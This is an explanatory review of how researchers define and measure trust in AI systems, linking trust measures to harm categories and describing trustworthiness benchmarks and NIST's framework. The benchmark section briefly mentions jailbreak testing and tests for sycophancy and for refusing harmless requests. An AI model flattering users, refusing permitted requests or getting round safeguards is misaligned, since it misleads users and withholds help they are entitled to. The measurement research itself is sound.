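# Measuring trust in AI systems, and what the measures say about harm to relationships and society

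## What trust in an AI system means

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attitude of a person who expects an AI system to help them and stands to lose something if it does not. Engineers studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before today's chatbots, and psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since studied it too. Researchers now measure trust by testing systems, questioning users, counting how often people follow a system's advice, reading records of use and surveying the public. They do so partly because people can be harmed by relying on a faulty system, or lose the help of a sound one by distrusting it.

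Researchers can measure an AI system's *trustworthiness*, a user's *trust* in it, and the user's *reliance* on it. Suppose a man who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, such as how often it answers drug questions correctly and whether it flags the ones it cannot answer. The man's trust is an attitude, so the researcher has to ask him about it. His reliance is behaviour, such as whether he takes the tablet on the chatbot's word or rings a pharmacist first. He may rely on the chatbot without trusting it much if the pharmacy is shut, or trust it completely but not act on its answer if he has no ibuprofen.

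Researchers have often measured one of these and called it another. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust in explainable AI, the field that tries to show users how a system works. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and counted how often they followed the machine's prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and gave them a questionnaire. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised trust, while Cheng's team found no effect. The two results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan had measured reliance.

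### The standard definition and where it came from

Most researchers on trust in AI use the definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated equipment. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt them. The agent can be a machine or another person.

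Lee and See drew on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, who had managers and employees in mind. They defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another does, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control them. In their model that willingness depends partly on the person's general propensity to trust and partly on three qualities that they perceive in the other party:

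- *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A good analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
- *Integrity* is holding to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

An employee deciding whether to tell a mentor about a mistake needs the mentor to have some competence, some honesty and some attachment to the employee. A competent and honest mentor with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information for the company's benefit, and a kind but incompetent one might pass it to the wrong person.

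Lee and See adapted the list for machines, which do not have motives in the way mentors do. Ability became *performance*, or what the automation does and how dependably. Integrity became *process*, or how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence became *purpose*, or why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. The man with the sore back might have good evidence of the chatbot's performance, because it has been right before, but very little about its process and only the company's advertising about its purpose.

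The two definitions also differ in that one describes a willingness and the other an attitude. Lee and See distinguished four steps: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the second step and reliance the last. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can affect whether trust leads to reliance. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour will therefore attribute the effects of other factors to trust.

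Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish a system's actual qualities from users' impression of them, which is based on limited and sometimes irrelevant cues. Trust depends on this impression, known as perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can build a safe and accurate system, but they cannot program people to see it that way. Questionnaires tend to mix perceived trustworthiness with trust itself. "Do you trust ChatGPT?" measures trust and "Is ChatGPT reliable?" measures perceived trustworthiness, but many questionnaires include both kinds of question. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly, or even that they should.

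### Why trust needs risk

Both definitions include vulnerability because someone who loses nothing when the other party fails has no need for trust. Mayer and colleagues use this condition to separate trust from several things that resemble it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. This looks like trust, but the employee feels little risk. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees would not trust him with bad news. A farmer who plants crops risks losing them if the rain fails, but he does not trust the weather, because trust requires vulnerability to another party.

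Trust is an attitude, and it puts a person at risk only when they act on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. If that is right, someone whose trust in a chatbot stays the same could follow its soup recipe but reject its advice on a drug dose. Mayer and colleagues therefore consider the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete until someone adds "to do what?"

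*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) turns this into a requirement on experiments. Before measuring trust, researchers should check that participants consider some outcome both bad for them and possible. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score meets both conditions, since a wrong score may lead to a default, while a volunteer labelling easy sentences for a study meets neither. The paper applies a rough version of this test to seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models, checking whether the task takes a person real effort, so that they depend on the machine, and whether a mistake would matter. Two or three of the seven pass. By this standard, much published "trust" data may reflect something weaker, such as a favourable impression of a system whose mistakes would not have mattered to participants.

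### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when its level matches what the system can do. People who trust a system more than its capabilities justify may over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People who trust a system too little may under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

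An average can hide poor calibration. Lee and See say trust has low *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and low *specificity* when a person trusts every function of a system equally, though some work better than others. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and Miller quote, trusts his word processor with short documents and is equally sure that it will crash on long ones. A single score for his trust in the program would fall between these two beliefs and reflect neither.

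Calibration concerns the level of trust. Jacovi and Miller also ask what caused it. They treat trust as a belief that a system will keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race, and they call the trust *warranted* if the system's capacity to keep that contract caused it. For example, a user who trusts an accurate model because of its attractive interface has the right level of trust for the wrong reason, and would go on trusting the model if it became less accurate. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers similarly do not consider trust *justified* when a person happens to trust correctly but has no indication that they should.

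Under the causal definition, a researcher can test how much trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The more trust rises or falls with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted. A single measurement cannot show this, and Jacovi and Miller describe the methods for testing it as underdeveloped.

Distrust is more than a lack of trust, because a person who distrusts a system believes it will probably fail them and refuses to depend on it. Like trust, distrust can be warranted, as when a person distrusts a system because it really is incapable. Warranted distrust is useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for what it does well and protects them from relying on it for the rest. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction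 measure and report distrust.

The man with the sore back could be in any of four positions.

| | The chatbot is trustworthy on drug questions | The chatbot is untrustworthy on drug questions |
|---|---|---|
| **He has high trust** | Calibrated trust. He follows correct advice. | Too much trust. He may take a harmful combination without checking. |
| **He has low trust** | Too little trust. He may ignore a correct warning. | Calibrated low trust, and warranted distrust if the chatbot's failings caused it. He asks a pharmacist. |

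A questionnaire measures how much people trust a system but not whether the system is trustworthy. A score of six out of seven is therefore a good sign if the system is trustworthy and a danger sign if it isn't. Similarly, a redesign that raises users' trust helps them if they had been ignoring good advice, but puts them at risk if they had been sensibly cautious. For this reason, Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, and put a system's trustworthiness ahead of people's trust in it.

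### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

Some philosophers think the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake. They use a distinction from Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that AI systems have no goodwill towards anyone.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against a proposal by a group of experts advising the European Commission that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan lists five components of trust between people. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other competent to do it, is vulnerable to the other's actions, may feel betrayed if the other fails, and has some view of the other's motive. AI satisfies the first three but not the last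 two, because it has no emotions from which goodwill could come and cannot bear responsibility for breaking a commitment. AI does fit a "rational" account of trust, which ignores motives and treats trust as a prediction that the other will perform, but Ryan replies that such a prediction is only reliance. He uses "reliance" more broadly than Lee and See, who apply it only to behaviour. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

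Opponents have attacked different parts of this view. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion's definition of trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Under this definition, a system could acquire obligations from the function its designers gave it, and goodwill would be welcome but not necessary. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a compromise in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Mark Coeckelbergh allows for "quasi trust" in machines that appear to us as social others, but Ryan dismisses this as misplaced trust.

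Everett and colleagues ask how people treat machines, and leave open the philosophical question of whether a machine can take part in a relationship of trust. There is evidence that people act as though it can. They apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In one study that the review cites, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five.

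This last reply seems sufficient for measurement, because a questionnaire records an attitude, and people can have an attitude towards something that does not deserve it. Ryan's argument still affects how to read the answers, because many trust questionnaires ask about integrity or good intentions as well as performance. If Ryan is right, a user who gives a chatbot the highest score for benevolence has misunderstood what it is, however accurate its answers are, and that part of the score can never be calibrated the way trust in its accuracy can.

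### Kinds of harm

Too much trust is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but doesn't always. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) provide a widely applicable list of harms in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They coded every description of harm they found in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the results into five categories.

*Representational harms* occur when a system reproduces beliefs that place some social groups below others. Latanya Sweeney found, for instance, that searches for names associated with Black people more often brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest". *Allocative harms* occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups, as when software that matches candidates with employers favours men's résumés. *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a system works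 worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

A later review connects nearly all published trust measures to the remaining two categories. *Interpersonal harms* arise when a system damages relations between people or communities, and include a weakened sense of self and agency. *Social-system harms* are large-scale effects on society, such as greater inequality or unstable institutions.

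| Category | Sub-type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | Creators change what they post for fear that an algorithm will hide it |
| Interpersonal | Technology-facilitated violence | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his former partner's air conditioning |
| Interpersonal | Diminished health and well-being | An app keeps sending pregnancy-related messages after a miscarriage |
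| Interpersonal | Privacy violation | A shop's analytics infer a daughter's pregnancy before her father knows of it |
| Social-system | Information harms | Recommender systems spread deliberately false stories |
| Social-system | Cultural harms | An image search for "thug" returns mostly Black men |
| Social-system | Political and civic harms | Automated accounts create an illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |
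| Social-system | Macro socio-economic harms | Image generators undercut the market for creative work |
| Social-system | Environmental harms | Training models consumes large amounts of energy |

These two categories are very broad. Shelby and colleagues placed 66 of their initial codes under interpersonal harm and 68 under social-system harm, compared with 10 to 14 under each of the others. Readers therefore learn little from a link between a trust measure and "interpersonal harm" unless the sub-type is named. The team finished coding its sources in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Many of its examples of damaged relations involve recommender systems, advertising and connected devices. There is no separate sub-type for a person's attachment to a conversational system, which would probably come under agency or well-being.

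Harms also differ in how closely they are tied to an individual user. If a man takes the wrong tablet on a chatbot's advice, a researcher could trace the harm to one answer and one decision. Shelby and colleagues describe social-system harms as often indirect, building up downstream without any single incident behind them. Researchers can't observe damage to public information, for example, by watching one person trust one chatbot.

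### What makes a trust measure a good one

Trust is a *construct*, which means that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from people's answers or actions. Two separate properties determine how far they can rely on that inference.

The first is *scale reliability*, the consistency of a measure's scores, not the reliability of the AI system. Researchers check whether the items in a questionnaire agree with one another, and whether people who answer it twice get similar scores. On Julian Rotter's scale of trust in other people, which Lee and See cite, agreement among items was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect, and the correlation between two sittings seven months apart was 0.56. A low correlation between sittings is hard to interpret, because trust in a particular system ought to change when the system does.

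The second property is *validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. A questionnaire about how polished a chatbot's sentences are could give beautifully consistent scores and still have no validity as a measure of trust. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

- *Construct validity* is the overall case that scores behave as the theory of the construct says they should, for example by falling when a system starts to make obvious mistakes.
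- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as a second trust questionnaire.
- *Criterion validity* is a relation between scores and some outcome outside the questionnaire, such as whether people accept the system's advice.
- *Predictive validity* is criterion validity where the outcome comes later, so that today's scores forecast it.

A measure can do well on some kinds of validity and badly on others. The 12-item Trust between People and Automation (TPA) scale, the most common questionnaire in this research, could agree closely with other trust scales and still fail to predict what respondents do the following week. To warn of harm, a trust score needs predictive validity, with the harm itself as the outcome.

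## Reviews of the literature: which trust measures exist and which harms they are linked to

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) asked how computing researchers measure whether an AI system follows ethical principles, and which harms those measures could warn of. They took eleven principles, including fairness, privacy, dignity and trust, from an earlier survey of ethics guidelines and looked for peer-reviewed papers that proposed a way to measure any of them.

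The team searched the ACM and IEEE libraries of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. Their first search terms returned over 8,000 results, so they tested 108 narrower queries and kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers. They found another 310 by following citations, and three experts recommended 40 more. After screening, 257 papers remained, with 791 proposed measures in total. The team left out robots and other systems with a physical body.

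For each measure, the researchers recorded which component of the system it assesses: the input data, the model, the output, the interaction between user and output, or the whole system. They also recorded the property measured, the hazard an abnormal value might indicate, and the harm that could follow, using the five categories of Shelby and colleagues. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting public dataset of 12,067 entries in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*.

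| Principle | Measures | What they mostly assess | Harms they mostly point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | Model or output (87.5%) | Representational, allocative or quality-of-service (95.6%) |
| Transparency | 167 | Model or output (67.7%) | Social-system (83.2%) |
| Privacy | 112 | Input data (63.4%) | Interpersonal (95.5%) |
| Trust | 84 | Interaction between user and output (96.4%) | Interpersonal or social-system (96.4%) |
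| The other seven together | 79 | Interaction between user and output (62.0%) | Interpersonal or social-system (100%) |

The rows add up to more than 791 because some measures count under two principles.

Trust measures stand out because almost all of them, 81 of 84, assess what happens between a person and the system's output. These 81 make up about two-fifths of all measures of that interaction. By contrast, researchers can usually test a model for fairness without anyone using it.

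The coders also linked 81 of the 84 trust measures to interpersonal or social-system harm. The review links 231 measures in total to interpersonal harm, and at most 193 of these can belong to the other principles, so at least 38 are trust measures. The same subtraction for social-system harm gives at least eight trust measures.

Both categories are narrower than they sound. The interpersonal measures cover privacy, agency and well-being, but not technology-facilitated violence. The social-system measures all cover information or the environment, and none covers culture, politics or the economy. The trust measures among them presumably concern information, since trust measures have little to do with energy use. The review therefore does not link trust measures to damage to elections, for example.

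### What researchers ask and count

The 84 measures are only a small part of the research on trust. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, found 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. They searched five databases, including one for medicine, and they included robots and self-driving cars. They also read 128 of the most cited articles closely to see how researchers had measured trust. Some of the best-known studies used very different methods:

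- Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced a popular method for explaining a model's predictions, asked people whether they would trust a given prediction. They also let people choose between models and counted the chosen one as trusted. They did not define trust.
- Choi and Ji asked people whether autonomous vehicles were dependable and reliable, and whether they could trust them overall. They adapted the questions from research on online shopping.
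- Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator and asked eight questions, including how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely. They also recorded distractions and changes in heart rate.
- Zanker tested a website that recommended spa resorts. He asked people whether they trusted its information and whether they worried about what it did with their data.

Only some of these measure trust as an attitude. Choosing a model is behaviour, and calling a car dependable is a judgement of its trustworthiness. The possible harms also differ: Zanker's question about data bears on loss of privacy, a form of interpersonal harm, while a high score for a car's dependability could at most be a sign of over-reliance.

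Researchers measure trust in many different ways, even when they use standardised questionnaires. Of the 128 articles, 74 used one, and the most common, the TPA scale, appeared in 17. The others drew on 51 different sources, most of which were used in only one or two studies. In 35 articles, the researchers wrote their own questions.

Benk and colleagues also found that 56 of the 128 articles applied no theoretical model of trust and only six derived their hypotheses from one. Only 11 measured perceived risk, although the standard definitions make risk a condition of trust. More articles measured people's performance (33), the system's perceived usefulness (16) or its ease of use (14) alongside trust. The review does not list agency or well-being among the variables measured with trust. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has become just a convenient word. If it has, researchers cannot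 assume that a link to harm found with one trust measure will hold for another.

### From accepting advice to losing agency

Rismani and colleagues connect measures to harms using ideas from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of parts. In a steam boiler, for example, pressure is an *attribute*, an observable property of a component, and a gauge measures it. The maximum safe pressure is the *criterion*. Pressure above that level is a hazard, and harm occurs if the boiler explodes and injures someone. The same steps apply to two measures of how people deal with an AI system.

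| Step | Acceptance rate | Perceived understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Interaction between user and output | Interaction between user and output |
| Attribute | The system's influence on the user's decisions | The user's sense of how the system works |
| Measure | How often the user follows the system's suggestions | The user's ratings of their own understanding |
| Hazard | The user is unduly influenced or over-reliant | The user cannot interpret the system, or a poor explanation misleads them |
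| Possible harm | Loss of agency (interpersonal) | Misinformed decisions (social-system) |

In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) had people work on a task with an AI teammate and deceived some of them into thinking it was human. People accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI, and the researchers took this to mean that they trusted it more. However, people who worked with a poorly performing teammate rated it as more competent and helpful when they thought it was human.

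The abstract of this study presents distrust of AI as an obstacle to cooperation and does not mention over-reliance or loss of agency. Zhang and colleagues treated frequent acceptance as a sign of trust, which they wanted to encourage, while the reviewers treated it as a possible warning.

Researchers cannot tell from an acceptance rate alone whether someone relies too much on an AI system, because the rate does not depend on whether the suggestions were correct. Suppose an accountant accepts 90 of 100 suggestions from a system that sorts expenses. If those 90 were correct and the ten she rejected were wrong, she made the right decision every time. If only 60 of the 100 were correct, she accepted at least 30 mistakes. Experiments on reliance use formulas that account for which suggestions were correct.

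Her acceptance rate may not even show that the system influenced her. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) points out that a person who agrees with an AI may have trusted it or may have reached the same answer alone. A high opinion of a system also may not be a hazard in itself, since users in the study who rated the AI's performance above their own were more likely to benefit from its recommendations. Those who rated the two about equally tended to do worse with its help.

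Over-reliance also differs from loss of agency. The accountant might accept 30 wrong suggestions and still be free to reject any of them and able to do the work herself. A colleague whose manager demands a written reason for every rejection might accept just as many without trusting the system at all. He has lost some control over his work, but their acceptance rates would be the same. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by asking both people how much control they feel they have, or by testing whether they can still do the job without the system. Rismani and colleagues found questionnaires on perceived control, which come closer to measuring agency than acceptance rates do.

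### From feeling informed to being misinformed

Rismani and colleagues use perceived understanding as an example of a measure linked to social-system harm. The reasoning is that people who cannot tell how a system reaches its answers may make badly informed decisions. Rismani and colleagues do not say whether they counted this measure under trust, transparency or both.

*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Wang and Yin, 2022) reports three randomised experiments on four common types of explanation. The experiments tested whether each type improved people's understanding of a model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and supported calibrated trust. Many of the explanations did none of these when people knew little about the subject of the decision. Explanations that showed how much each piece of information had contributed to the prediction did better when people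 knew more about the subject.

Low perceived understanding could therefore be a useful warning, but people who report high understanding may be wrong. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from a comparison of several types of explanation. People found a "transparent" explanation, which showed how the whole algorithm worked, easier to understand than a "Shapley" explanation, which divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. But scores on tests of understanding were higher with the Shapley explanation.

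A more persuasive explanation may also raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers showed people charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust, and the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for part of the rise in trust. These ratings record how people felt, so a fluent but inaccurate text might raise both while leaving readers misinformed.

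Perceived understanding also differs in scale from harm to public information, because it describes one person's view of one system. Public information may not suffer at all if a thousand people misunderstand a film recommender, but it might if the same number misunderstand a system that many newsrooms use to check facts. To judge the harm, a researcher would have to know how widely people use the system and what they do with its output, and the questionnaire records neither.

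### How much the classification can prove

Rismani and colleagues linked trust measures to harms by judging what each measure might signal. Two of them coded the first 100 measures separately, then met to settle their differences. The two coded the rest together, with the lead author handling most of them. When a measure could point to several harms, they followed the framing of the paper it came from. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this involved some subjectivity and that a different list of harms might have produced different results.

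Because the measures are grouped according to their source papers, almost the same question can appear under different harms. One study of automated decisions asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". That question appears under allocative harm because the study was about fairness. A user might give the same answer to Wang and Yin's measure of perceived understanding, but that measure appears under social-system harm because it comes from research on explanations.

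Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. To do this for acceptance rates, researchers would have to follow people over time, record how often they accept a system's advice, and check whether those who accept wrong advice most often later have less control over their decisions. They would also have to rule out the reverse explanation, that people with little control accept more advice. Without such evidence, the 96.4% figure shows only how reviewers sorted the measures, not how often high or low trust leads to harm. Experiments on how AI affects relations between people provide some evidence of harm, but this classification did not include them.

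The list of harms also partly explains the figure. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms all involve differences between social groups, such as when a speech recogniser makes more errors for Black speakers. An average trust score for all users cannot show such differences, so coders have little reason to place it under any of these three, which leaves only the two broad categories. Coders also placed all the measures for the seven less common principles, from dignity to sustainability, in those two categories, which suggests that the two cover most measures that do not compare groups.

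Trust measures could reveal harms to particular groups if researchers reported them by group. Suppose a medical chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Bengali, and speakers of both languages follow all its advice. Their acceptance rates would be the same, but the Bengali speakers would follow wrong advice four times as often. This would be a quality-of-service harm, and a researcher could find it only by comparing both reliance and accuracy across the two languages. It might also become an allocative harm if the advice determined who sought treatment.

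There is evidence that reliance on AI and its effects differ between people. Zhang and colleagues found that people's expertise considerably influenced how they cooperated with an AI, and the explanations Wang and Yin tested worked better for people who knew the subject. People who have had less access to education or professional advice might be less able to notice an AI's mistakes, though these findings concern expertise rather than social groups. Research on trust is poorly suited to studying how such differences vary around the world, since 80.5% of the articles Benk and colleagues collected came from rich Western countries.

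### No agreed danger level and little measurement over time

Only 213 of the 791 measures of AI ethics (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, users have no stated way to tell which values indicate a problem. Few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where the threshold should be. Most of the criteria concerned fairness, where equal treatment of two groups provides an obvious reference point. Rismani and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged one. This threshold is open to dispute, but auditors can use it to decide when to investigate.

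Such a threshold is harder to set for trust, because the right amount depends on the system. A useful criterion would have to compare trust or reliance with the system's accuracy on the same task. It might limit how often people follow wrong advice, with a lower limit for drug doses than for restaurant recommendations. Measurement alone cannot determine how many mistakes are acceptable, so someone would still have to decide.

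Another weakness is that measurements often don't track change over time. A person might check every answer from a chatbot in the first week, check only the surprising ones by the third month, and later find that they can no longer do the work without it. An hour-long experiment would not detect this loss of agency. Rismani and colleagues found no discussion of how a measure could support long-term monitoring, except in a few papers on energy use and emissions. Benk and colleagues examined 128 of the most cited trust studies and found that 88 measured trust only once.

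Self-reports are even harder to interpret. Measures based on people's perceptions made up 17.3% of the 791 measures and were especially common under interpersonal and social-system harm. Rismani and colleagues assigned each one to a category but found it difficult to determine which hazards and harms it signals. The links for trust questionnaires may therefore be among the least certain in the review. Rismani and colleagues advise developers against optimising a system for such scores, which a company could raise by making its chatbot sound more confident. But they also warn against ignoring the scores, because a user's report of feeling powerless or disrespected may be the first sign of harm.

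The review searched databases only up to August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and concentrated on systems built for particular applications. When a system recommends whether to approve a loan, a researcher can count how often loan officers follow its recommendations. This measure is harder to apply to a chatbot, which may draft a person's emails and discuss their marriage, often without recommending anything they could accept or reject.

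Researchers have since written questionnaires for generative AI. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists several, including one by Rafikova and Voronin that covers attachment to a chatbot as well as the chatbot's competence and reliability. Attachment is more relevant to relationship harm than an acceptance rate is. But someone who has withdrawn from friends and someone who simply enjoys the conversation could both score high, and researchers would have to ask about their friendships to tell them apart.

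## Tests of the system alone: trustworthiness scores and stated confidence

Researchers can also test the AI system without involving users. They give a model a set of prompts, grade its responses and combine the grades into a score. The prompts and grading rules together are called a *benchmark*. Many benchmarks have "trust" in their names, but they measure trustworthiness.

### How a benchmark produces a score

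Trustworthiness benchmarks usually test at least five qualities, which *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

- *Truthfulness* is how rarely the model gives wrong information, whether the cause is its own limits or a misleading prompt. One common test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions to which models often give fluent but false answers.
- *Safety* is the absence of toxic or harmful content. Testers often use "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
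- *Fairness* means that responses do not put any group of users at a disadvantage. Testers may change only a person's sex or ethnicity in a prompt and see whether the answer changes.
- *Robustness* is steady performance when the input changes, for example because of spelling mistakes or a deliberate attack.
- *Privacy* covers recognising when personal data is at risk and refusing unauthorised requests for it.

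Two early benchmarks, DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024), combined such tests on a large scale. DecodingTrust scored OpenAI's GPT models on eight qualities, including toxicity, stereotypes and three forms of robustness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes it as one of the first broad evaluations of commercial models. TrustLLM scored 16 models on six qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, which concerns moral judgement. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) explains that these six qualities are divided into 31 narrower parts, such as how often a model invents facts or leaks private information, and that testers score each part by averaging results from different datasets.

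The models in those evaluations are now obsolete, and fixed questions become less useful once they are public, because they can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune a model to do well on them. *TrustLDM* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for both weaknesses. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tried to avoid these weaknesses with TrustGen, a successor to TrustLLM that keeps changing its questions. One part of the software gathers new material, such as by browsing the web, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording. TrustGen also tests for sycophancy and for excessive caution, such as refusing harmless requests.

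The 19 language models in TrustGen had average scores between about 75 and 83 out of 100. These small differences mean little, especially since 16 of the models have identical scores for fairness and privacy in the published table, which looks like a mistake. Huang and colleagues also warn that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in every context.

Some newer benchmarks cover a single field, where a general score may be a poor guide. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about US case law. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests models only on mental health. Its eight parts include tests of whether a model recognises a crisis and directs the person to urgent help, and whether it resists sycophancy. These tests are more closely related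 to interpersonal harm than a general robustness test, but the benchmark cannot measure what happens to people who receive the answers.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

The simplest way to combine the parts of a benchmark is to average them. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares small language models by averaging their scores on four of TrustLLM's qualities. One compressed model scored worse than another on ethics, privacy and robustness, but had a higher average (61.4% against 58.0%) because its fairness score was much higher (54.5% against 29.8%). The average does not show whether better fairness makes up for worse privacy.

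Giving some tests more weight than others can change which model scores highest. Steinle, of the research organisation MITRE, reweighted DecodingTrust's eight tests and recalculated the results for eight models. The table shows two of those models, with the tests grouped into robustness and everything else.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (average of three tests) | 76.5 | 60.7 |
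| Everything else (average of five tests) | 64.9 | 83.1 |
| Score with equal weight on all eight tests | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| Score with 60% of the weight on robustness | 71.9 | 69.7 |

Llama 2 scores higher than GPT-4 with equal weights, but GPT-4 scores higher when robustness has more than about 54% of the weight, because it leads by 15.8 points on robustness and trails by 18.2 on the rest. A bank whose chatbot faces constant attacks might reasonably choose such weights, while a school might care more about toxic language. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. When Steinle averaged TrustLLM's results, GPT-4 scored well above a Llama 2 model of the same size.

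Some rankings depend less on the choice of weights. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) combines three scores into one, and the order of the top and bottom models stayed the same under two other sets of weights. Weights matter most when models have opposite strengths, as GPT-4 and Llama 2 did.

Steinle proposes drawing many sets of weights at random and reporting how often each model comes first. When no preference was set among TrustLLM's six qualities, GPT-4 came first in about 45% of the draws, and 16 of the 21 models never did. This method accounts for disagreement about weights, but it only compares models with one another, so a model could come first in every draw and still be untrustworthy.

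An average also lets good scores compensate for a dangerous one. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents that use software tools, limits this by capping the total at 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical parts scores below 30. With equal weights, an agent that scored 95 on nine parts and 20 on security would average 87.5, but the cap would reduce its score to 30. However, the framework's default weights have no empirical basis.

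### NIST's characteristics and its draft model of user trust

Governments have also tried to define trustworthiness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- *valid and reliable*: it does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so;
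- *safe*: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- *secure and resilient*: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events;
- *accountable and transparent*: people can get information about the system and its outputs;
- *explainable and interpretable*: people can find out how it works and what its outputs mean;
- *privacy-enhanced*: it helps people keep control of their personal information;
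- *fair, with harmful bias managed*.

"Valid" here describes the system rather than a measurement. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, but it leaves weights and thresholds to human judgement, partly because the characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data is scarce. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which fits a cap like AgentAudit's better than a plain average.

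An earlier NIST draft dealt with the user's side. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a system's qualities affect trust only as far as the user perceives them. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, but it remains an unusually explicit attempt to connect test results to a person's trust. It represents trust as a number between 0 and 1:

trust = the user's general readiness to trust AI × the system's perceived trustworthiness

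Perceived trustworthiness is the user experience, such as how easy the system is to use, multiplied by *perceived technical trustworthiness*. This last quantity depends on nine characteristics, including accuracy, security and privacy. Each has a *pertinence*, or how much it matters for the task, and a *sufficiency*, or whether it is good enough given the risk:

sufficiency = measured value of the characteristic ÷ risk on a scale from 1 to 10

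perceived technical trustworthiness = the sum of pertinence × sufficiency over all nine characteristics

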